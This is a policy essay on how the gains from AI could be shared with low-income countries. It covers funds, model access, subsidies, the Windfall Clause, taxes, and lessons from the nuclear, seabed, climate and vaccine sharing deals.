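The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". To leave the bottom tier, a country needs a minimum of computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models. Private investors are unlikely to pay for this because the returns are too low. The report therefore recommends a small amount of local compute, supplemented by cloud services and funded by taxes, philanthropy or aid. In 2024,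 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, which would leave many donors without a local plan to follow.

The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI would help pay for that minimum. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General appealed for the money at the New Delhi summit in February. According to UN India, he said the target was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of Amazon or Apple. No government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund so far. Xinhua reports that in November the Bridgetown summit was still urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

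Other schemes have raised or sought money separately. The smaller sums in the table come from Dennis and colleagues.

| Scheme | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and UNDP | $10 billion | Target |
| UN Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | Target |
| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya | $1 billion | Investment the companies announced in 2024 |
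| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Pledge, 2024 |
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners | $100 million | Commitment, 2023 |
| US Export-Import Bank loans and guarantees for buying American AI | Under $8 million | Approved from 2020 to 2023 |

The two largest sums are targets. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African initiative began work in five countries in October. The Kenyan investment is a business venture whose owners expect a return, and a loan to buy American software has to be repaid even if the software isn't useful.

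Even if the Global Fund raised its full $3 billion, that would be a one-time sum of less than $5 for each of the about 620 million people in low-income countries. It could pay for language data, training and a few regional pools, but not compensation for lost jobs. The UN is also poorly placed to collect the money. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) recounts Guterres's warning in January 2026 that the organisation risked "imminent financial collapse", and rich countries are cutting aid sharply. A donor might relabel existing health aid as a contribution to the fund. To prevent this, the fund's managers could publish each donor's total aid before and after its contribution.

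### Ways to share a model

A company can let people use its model without giving them a copy. Most people use models through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets a ministry's software, for example, send requests to the developer's computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses this kind of access and a second option for a model that the United States and its allies might build together. Under the second option, the project would transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each member country, which would then serve local users. Open weights give the most access, because anyone can download the model.

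| Form of access | Who can cut it off | Who can stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
| App or API | The developer or its government | The developer |
| Copy with a licensed local organisation | The local organisation and its government; the developer only with difficulty | The local organisation |
| Open weights | Nobody, once users have a copy | Nobody, reliably |

The more firmly a country holds a model, the less anyone else can do if somebody there misuses it.

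Open weights are free to download but can be expensive to run. Suppose the Ethiopian health service from the earlier example handles a million exchanges a month in English at a cost of $1,000 through an API. If it rented eight chips at $2.50 an hour each to run an open model itself around the clock, it would pay $14,600 a month. This would be cheaper than the API only above about 14.6 million exchanges a month. A small ministry would therefore do better to pay a commercial host to run the open model, and keep a copy of the weights in case it had to move.

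The main advantage of open weights is that local developers can adapt them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) cites N-ATLAS, a Nigerian open-source model that works in several of the country's languages. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) is more doubtful, noting that most people can benefit from a drug that AI helped to discover without being able to operate the model. This is less true of an AI farming adviser, which is useless to someone who cannot understand it.

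The supply of open models also depends on a few companies. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Dennis and colleagues warn that rising development costs or a less competitive market could lead companies to stop releasing open models, so a country that builds its health service on them cannot assume it will get a newer version.

### Subsidised access

In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That was 21 per cent of the average annual income in a country where this income was $1,145, the World Bank's upper limit for the low-income group at the time. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do for other services. According to Dennis and colleagues, this would be difficult because users in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and because several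 AI companies were already selling at a loss. OpenAI's cheaper plan shows that some reduction is possible, though its price is still high for a farmer in Malawi.

Governments or foundations could pay the difference. A $5 monthly subscription for ten million people, fewer than 2 per cent of the population of low-income countries, would cost $600 million a year. At that rate, the whole Global Fund would last five years. Subsidising particular services, such as a prescription checker for clinics, would be more efficient because one account can help thousands of patients. Donors could also promise to buy a tool that meets a set standard, such as an accurate crop adviser in ten African languages, and let companies compete to build it.

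Any such subsidy will not reach people who are offline. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47 per cent of city dwellers had internet access, compared with 12 per cent of rural people. Since roughly 43 per cent of the region's people live in cities, about three quarters of internet users there are city dwellers. Women in the region were 37 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet. A subsidy that paid the same amount for every user would mostly help people in cities, and would help more men than women.

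Some of the money would also pay for access that people were going to get anyway. Meta's Llama 2 models had hundreds of millions of downloads in more than 150 countries without any aid programme, and prices have fallen very quickly since. Planners should therefore spend on what companies are likely to neglect, such as rural connections and languages with few paying customers.

### Balancing access with safety

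*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Because safety is part of the definition, a project that gave every country a tool for designing viruses would not count as benefit sharing. The GovAI report instead treats danger mainly as a possible side effect of sharing.

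A planner could apply this by asking how much harm a system could do and whether anyone could undo its release. An app that recognises cassava disease is close to harmless, so its developer can publish the weights. A general-purpose model needs tests first, including tests in languages where safeguards are weak. A model that finds security flaws in banking software should probably stay on its developer's computers, where defenders can use it once the developer has checked their identity. This is called structured access, which *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* compares to a keycard that opens only certain rooms.

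Deciding who controls access is difficult. If one company or government decides alone what is dangerous, the third pillar can override the other two, and the decision-maker may treat a commercial secret as a security risk. A fairer procedure would give recipient countries some seats on the committee that classifies systems, publish the committee's reasons where that is safe, and let applicants appeal.

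The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also collected practical proposals at a workshop before the New Delhi summit. The most developed is a public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payment system. Its first centre, with Indian supercomputers, would offer computing credits, host multilingual models and train officials from partner countries. Other proposals include patent pools, in which owners jointly license their inventions on easier terms, and coalitions of countries with the same practical need, whether they are in the North or the South. For example, Malawi and a rural Canadian province might both want a model that works on a poor internet connection.

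### The hard case of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The partners it named at launch, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, were all American, so they included no bank, ministry or incident response team from a developing country. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model.

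There is a good argument for keeping the list of recipients short. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach would be 39 per cent with 50 recipients and 87 per cent with 200. Poorer countries also benefit from repairs to shared software. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a security flaw, a bank in Lilongwe that uses Linux is safer as soon as it installs the update.

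But many banks and ministries install updates late, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. The programme can therefore expose these organisations even as it protects those that update quickly. It also does nothing for software used in only one country, such as a national pension system written by a local contractor. Inviting all six incident response teams in low-income countries would hardly have lengthened the list of invitees. Anthropic could have kept the model on its own computers, logged what the teams did and closed any account an attacker had taken over.

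Early access matters because such an advantage is temporary. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. Defenders who get access after those seven months will face attackers with comparable tools.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice.

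A foreign hospital that used one of those models could lose access even if it had broken no rule and its supplier did not want to cut it off. Nineteen days is a long time for a clinic to go without a tool its staff rely on. Buying from a second American company would have given little protection, since the same government could restrict both.

A Chinese supplier is an obvious alternative, but in October China proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences.

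If the final list resembles the draft, Africans will be able to use DeepSeek's chatbot as before, though China could later cut off that access. A government that wants a Chinese company to install a powerful model in its own data centre, where China could not later withdraw it, may have to wait for Beijing's approval. The safest response for a ministry is to save a copy of a good open-weight model now and run its services on that copy for a day every few months, to learn what would stop working if it lost access to other models.

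### The Windfall Clause

Sharing money avoids most of these problems because money alone is not enough to build a weapon. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose the Windfall Clause, a legally binding pledge that companies would make in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

The clause works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues measure the slices as shares of world output and offer their rates as an illustration. Suppose a company earns a yearly profit equal to 2 per cent of world output, which is $2.34 trillion at the 2025 level of $117 trillion.

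| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | What this company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.5 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $234 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0, because its profit stops at 2% |

The total is $244.5 billion, or about a tenth of the company's profit. That is more than the roughly $212 billion rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Divided among the 620 million people in low-income countries, it would be about $394 per person per year, which is at least a third of the average income in every one of those countries. Divided among everyone in the world, it would be $30 each.

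How the money is divided matters as much as the total amount. Dennis and colleagues ask whether it should be split equally among states, split equally among people, or go first to the poorest. If each of the UN's 193 members received an equal share, that share would be worth about $4,500 per person in Barbados and $5 per person in Nigeria.

Under the clause, companies would owe almost nothing on profits of the size made so far. The oil company Saudi Aramco earned $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history, and would have owed about $600 million, or less than half a per cent of that profit.

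The clause also raises much less if profit is spread across several companies. If ten companies each earned 0.2 per cent of world output, their combined profit would be the same $2.34 trillion, but each company would pay only $1.2 billion, and people in low-income countries would get $19 each instead of $394. Competition would presumably also lower prices, but that would mostly benefit people who buy a lot of AI. A drafter could fix the shortfall by applying the bands to the industry's combined profit and dividing the bill among the companies.

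A company could also reduce its payment by spending its profits on more data centres before the end of the year. Directors may object that they owe the money to shareholders. Dennis and colleagues reply that a public promise can improve a company's reputation enough to be worth making, but they admit that this argument gets weaker as the payment grows. They know of no company in the AI supply chain whose structure now requires it to hand over profits above a set level. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns came closest, but the company has since abandoned it.

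### Taxes and shares

Governments could tax AI profits without the companies' consent. Francesco Fuso Nerini proposes windfall taxes on extraordinary AI profits as one way to pay for environmental and development goals, according to the Environmental Change Institute at Oxford. If the United States taxed the whole $2.34 trillion at its current 21 per cent corporate rate, it would collect $491 billion and could match the Windfall Clause by sending half of that abroad. Political support for such a transfer may be hard to secure, since only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Countries without leading AI companies could instead tax AI sales to their own citizens, which would raise less but would not depend on a vote in Congress.

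Other writers prefer to spread ownership before the profits arrive. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* starts from the Windfall Clause and argues that giving people the opportunity to benefit from the outset can stop AI from widening inequality. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* makes a similar case for access to capital. Drawing on Rawls, it argues that redistribution meets more political resistance once someone already owns the wealth.

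Dennis and colleagues describe an international version, based on a proposal for an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across borders. If the body spent $3 billion on shares when the company in the example was worth $1 trillion, it would own 0.3 per cent. If the company later paid out its entire $2.34 trillion profit and had issued no new shares, the body would receive $7 billion a year, more than double what it had spent. To match the Windfall Clause, it would need about 10.4 per cent, which would cost over $100 billion.

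Shares are better protection than a promise, because the holder already owns them. They also pay out most when AI companies do best, which may be when call-centre workers in Manila are losing their jobs. But the company might fail, and a health minister would find it hard to justify spending vaccine money on shares in a Californian company. Companies could donate the shares, or governments could ask for them in return for land, electricity and minerals. A broad fund would be safer than a stake in one developer, since nobody knows which developer will succeed or whether chip makers will take the profits.

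### Dependence, coercion and capture

A country that depends on donated AI is easy to coerce, and its supplier may ask for a vote at the UN or a mining concession. Dennis and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a powerful state restricts a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to lift the restriction in return for something else. A negotiator can recognise this by comparing the offer with what the country would have had without the restriction.

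Refusing every offer would preserve independence, but it would also deprive clinics of tools that could help their patients. A government can accept a model and limit the risks of depending on it by insisting on a long notice period, keeping its own data in a format that other systems can read, and training people to run an alternative. It should be more careful about clauses that forbid it to develop a competing model or use another company's cloud, because these make leaving harder every year.

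Capture by local elites is mainly a problem with money, but it can also affect compute. For example, a minister's relatives may own the company that wins the contract for the regional data centre. *Democratising AI* (2023) warns that badly managed schemes for redistributing profits may make inequality worse. Donors can bypass the government and pay people directly, for example through mobile money. This works well where people have phones and identity documents, but it leaves out many who have neither. It also lets foreigners decide who gets large sums inside another country, which its parliament may reasonably resent.

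One compromise is to let the parliament choose the rule for dividing the money and let an independent body publish every payment. If the rule gave $394 to each adult and child, a villager who received $200 would know the payment was too small. Compute is harder to monitor because few people can tell whether a university got its fair share of chip-hours, so a shared compute pool should publish who its users are and how much time each one received.

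### Using benefits to win support for safety rules

Several proposals offer countries a share of AI's benefits in return for help keeping AI safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or build models for people whom companies neglect, and would offer membership to countries that agreed to stricter regulation or to limits on military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure international institution that would develop the most advanced AI while a moratorium applied everywhere else, with the benefits going to all signatories. Countries would have a reason to sign even without seeing the institution's research, because they would get the medicines it developed and a lower risk of catastrophe.

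The benefits offered to a government have to be worth more than the rules cost it. If inspections and lost business cost Nigeria 0.1 per cent of its economic output, that would be $290 million a year, about a tenth of the total the UN wants for its Global Fund. Training courses and a few cloud credits would not persuade a government to accept that cost. Money on the scale of the Windfall Clause might, but it would not exist until AI companies were already very powerful.

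The kind of help a donor gives also affects safety. A lagging state may stop racing if it expects a good income whoever wins. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology encourages the lagging state to race, because it brings that state close enough to think it could win. In a bargain with a serious competitor, cash, medicines and defensive software are therefore safer to share than algorithms or chips.

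A pure bargain would also neglect the poorest countries. Countries with data centres, engineers and money can most easily undermine a safety agreement, so they can demand the largest reward. The United Arab Emirates would do very well and Malawi would get almost nothing, although Malawians have the same claim to compensation for a risk they did not choose.

A plan can deal with this by separating two kinds of benefit. People in every poor country would get basic access and any payment for bearing risk, whatever their government had signed. Larger benefits, such as a share in a regional data centre or early access to a new model, would depend on safety conditions that recipients had helped to write and that also applied to the donors. A government that hid a dangerous training run would lose its place in the compute pool, but the country's clinics would keep their prescription-checking software.

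## Making promises to share hold

Malawi's clinics would keep that software only if its supplier honored a promise after Malawi had nothing left to offer. Rich countries have made similar promises about nuclear technology, seabed minerals, climate finance and vaccines. They usually delivered late or gave less than poorer countries expected, though they kept some parts of each deal much better than others.

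### Nuclear technology

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The first members had to start negotiating an inspection agreement within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months after that. The treaty set no timetable or amount for sharing technology, and it didn't specify who owed what to whom.

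Developing countries did get some benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, also helps about 150 countries use nuclear techniques in cancer treatment, farming and water management. Its main fund for this work relies on voluntary contributions. The target in the early 2020s was roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per country. Africa still has only one nuclear power station, which South Africa opened in 1984, seven years before it joined the treaty.

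A writer who worked at the IAEA argues in Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* that access to the most advanced nuclear science still depends on the priorities of a few states. This is one person's opinion, but India's history supports it. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, after which the main nuclear exporters tightened their rules for everyone. In 2008 they exempted India at the urging of the United States.

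### Seabed minerals

In the 1982 Law of the Sea convention, governments declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. They created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The convention also set the charges, and a mining company could choose to pay 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that. Companies also had to offer their technology for sale to the Authority's own mining enterprise, which member states would help to finance.

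The United States and several other industrial countries stayed out. Negotiators revised the deal in 1994 to bring them in, but the United States still did not join. The revision dropped the fixed charges, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the enterprise. It also allowed groups of states with a special interest in mining to block decisions.

Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, mainly because mining on land has been cheaper, so the Authority has had no mining revenue to share. It also isn't ready to distribute any. Hutchins (2026) reports in *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again* that the Authority's council again failed to finish the mining rules in July. According to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep-Sea Mining Code*, a fund to distribute the income was still a concept for the secretariat to develop.

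Meanwhile a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, has applied to mine international waters under American law and expects an answer by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Members of the Authority insist that only the Authority can regulate such mining, and they have discussed asking an international tribunal about the legal consequences of bypassing it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026)). But the Authority could hardly collect royalties from a mine it had not licensed. Poorer countries gave up their fixed terms to win US support, but did not get it.

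### Climate finance

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts the money. Its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that rich countries passed the target for the third year running in 2024. They first met it in 2022, two years late, and the target did not rise with inflation. The last column of the table shows what $100 billion would have become if it had risen with US consumer prices.

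| Year | Official total | $100 billion in 2009 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $121 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | $126 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $136 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $142 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $146 billion |

By that measure rich countries had still not kept the promise in 2024.

The word "mobilise" also left room for argument about what counts. The 2024 total includes $30.5 billion of private investment, which grew by a third while public finance fell by 2.6 per cent (eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*). Most of the public money is loans (Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*). The OECD counts a loan at its full value, so a $100 million loan to Kenya counts the same as a $100 million gift. Governments also never agreed on each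 country's share of the sum, so when they fell short in 2020, each could blame the others.

Nearly two thirds of the climate finance went to cutting emissions, which also benefits donors. A quarter went to adaptation, such as flood defences, which mostly benefits local people. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7 per cent of the total and about $15 per person. The OECD publishes its methods, but it counts the money at the donors' request. Figures for 2025, the pledge's last year, will not be available before 2027, when governments will already be working towards a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035.

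### COVID-19 vaccines

International health agencies set up COVAX in 2020 so that poorer countries would not have to wait years for COVID-19 vaccines. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that administered the scheme, planned for up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Of these, 950 million would go free to lower-income countries, up to 950 million to countries that paid for their own, and up to 100 million to refugees and others governments might not reach.

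COVAX delivered just under 1 billion doses in 2021. An independent evaluation, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), found that 833 million of them went to the lower-income group. That is 88 per cent of what the scheme had promised those countries. But about a third of the year's doses arrived in December, according to Press Herald's *Covax facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). Those doses came too late to protect people who caught the disease that spring.

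Rich countries bought vaccines directly from manufacturers on a scale that COVAX's designers did not expect. India then halted exports, which cut off the main supplier for lower-income countries. Gavi's *COVID-19 vaccinations shift to regular immunisation as COVAX draws to a close* (2023) also cites a lack of cash, which limited early contracts. Cooper and colleagues are less sure that more cash would have brought the doses sooner.

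The scheme still delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the end of 2023 and averted an estimated 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Supply came to exceed demand in 2022, partly because of donated doses, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). The reserve for refugees and people in conflict zones delivered only 2.5 million doses.

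### Pathogens and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to learn from this in the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they came off the production line. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its output and offer the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. The industry made about 11 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2021, so if every manufacturer had taken part, the WHO could have received up to 2.2 billion.

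None of this applies yet. The agreement opens for signature only after countries adopt a separate annex on how they will share pathogen samples and genetic data ("The World and Japan" Database). In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to finish the annex (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In November they were still aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

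Developing and industrial countries disagree mainly about when a user's obligations begin. Developing countries want users to sign binding contracts when they receive a sample or its genetic data, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*. The EU and other industrial countries worry that imposing full obligations that early would slow research and drive scientists to other sources.

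Withholding samples has worked before. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it could not afford the vaccines that companies might make from them. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a framework under which flu vaccine makers pay an annual contribution and sign supply contracts before a pandemic starts. But in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) doubts that this leverage is reliable, since companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Love would impose the duty to share when a manufacturer asks a government to authorise or buy its product.

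### What the kept parts had in common

| Deal | What held up better | What failed or stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Inspections | Technology sharing |
| Law of the Sea | Exploration licences, about 30 so far | Revenue and technology transfer |
| Climate finance | Money for cutting emissions | Money for adaptation and the poorest countries |
| COVAX | Doses that rich countries no longer needed | Doses in early 2021 |

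The giver's own interest explains most of this table. Nuclear powers wanted inspections, mining companies wanted licences, and donors wanted lower emissions. There are too few cases to tell how much each feature matters, but anyone drafting a promise about AI should assume that givers will become less generous when they run short themselves.

Payment before the need arises reduces that danger, as in the flu framework. It isn't enough if the goods are still in another country, as when India's export halt stopped doses that COVAX had ordered. A fixed amount and date make it easy to see when a promise has been missed. Rich countries visibly missed the climate target in 2020, which put pressure on them to catch up, whereas no developing country can prove a shortfall under Article IV. An independent count matters most when a promise is loosely worded, because whoever does the counting then decides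 what the promise meant.

The evidence on giving recipients control is mixed. Donors and industry shaped COVAX's early design, and Cooper and colleagues found that some poorer countries felt little ownership of it. But the 1982 seabed rules gave developing countries extensive control, and the countries with the money and technology stayed out. It is probably wiser to give recipients control over who receives the benefits and who checks delivery than over how the giver runs its business.

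### How far AI resembles these cases

A developer can copy a model's weights to Lilongwe in hours and still have the original, while a vaccine dose protects only one person. Dennis and colleagues note that software tends to spread more easily than physical technology. A promise to release weights should therefore be easier to keep than a promise to share vaccines, and anyone can check whether it was kept by downloading the file.

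Running the model is more like making vaccines, because chips are scarce. Suppose a developer can answer 100 million requests an hour and its customers want to send 120 million. Some customers will have to wait, and a Malawian clinic on a free account is likely to be among the last served. Reserving 2 per cent of capacity for users like the clinic would guarantee them 2 million requests an hour whatever other customers wanted, which a promise of "access" would not do.

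As with nuclear technology, whoever shares AI can always cite danger as a reason to stop. Recipients therefore need seats on whatever body judges that danger.

### Bargaining power that may not last

Poorer countries can now offer markets, minerals, labour and support for safety rules. Advanced AI may make some of these less valuable just as the largest payments fall due. Suppose a company owes a group of countries $1 billion a year. It has good reason to pay if they would otherwise shut it out of their markets, where it earns $3 billion in annual profit. But if its total profit grows twentyfold, and the debt with it, while its profit in those countries grows only fivefold, breaking its promise would save it $20 billion a year and lose it only $15 billion, leaving it $5 billion a year better off.

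Even if sharing would cost a rich giver little, that does little to ensure it keeps its promise. Advanced economies pledged to provide developing countries with $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but missed the target that year even though the sum was only about 0.2 per cent of their output. Countries with land and minerals may keep some leverage.

Recipients should therefore secure early whatever the giver cannot easily take back, such as trained engineers, copies of models, chips on their own territory, and money or shares held by a trustee. However, early payments will be small compared with what advanced AI might later earn. No wording of a promise would protect anyone against a company or state that became powerful enough to ignore the courts.

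### A vague pledge, redrafted

The first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter is "broadly distributed benefits". Nobody could prove that the company had broken it, since a free chatbot that works in most countries might satisfy it. The version below could apply to any large developer, and its figures are illustrative.

| Clause | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| From 1 January 2028, the company will reserve 2 per cent of the chips that run its models, in every hour, for public services in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. | "Benefits" becomes something an auditor can count, and "broadly" becomes a list of countries. An hourly share prevents the company from delivering everything in December. |
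| It will offer these services its newest released model on the same day as other customers. | The company cannot share only what it no longer needs. |
| If the services do not use all their hours, it will pay the market price of the rest into a trust for internet connections, language data and training. | Clinics that are offline cannot use chips, and the company should not profit from that. |
| It will deposit $220 million with the trust before the start date. If it supplies too little, the trustee will pay recipients twice the market price of the missing hours within 30 days. | Recipients have the money before they need it and do not have to sue. |
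| If a government forbids delivery, the company will pay the market price in cash. | An export ban would interrupt the service but would not cancel the debt. |
| An auditor whom the recipient governments choose will publish the hours and users every quarter. | The company does not count its own generosity. |
| The company may suspend a service for misuse, but after 14 days it needs the consent of a panel that both sides appoint. | It can act quickly in an emergency but cannot use safety as a permanent excuse. |
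| These duties last 15 years and bind anyone who buys the company. | A new owner cannot drop the promise. |

If the company ran its models on 500,000 chips, it would reserve 10,000 of them. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that capacity would be worth $219 million a year. The deposit would cover the penalties for two quarters in which the company supplied nothing. The main promise is a share of capacity, so it would grow with the company and need no adjustment for inflation, but the deposit would have to grow too.

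The auditor could confirm that a hospital had received its hours, but not that its patients were healthier. The trust could pay for trials to find that out, and move the hours to other services if the results were poor.

A company has little reason to replace a vague promise with a clause that would cost it $219 million a year. Following Love's advice about vaccines, a group of governments could make the clause a condition of selling AI to their ministries, hospitals and schools. They would need to do this while those sales are worth more to the company than the clause would cost.
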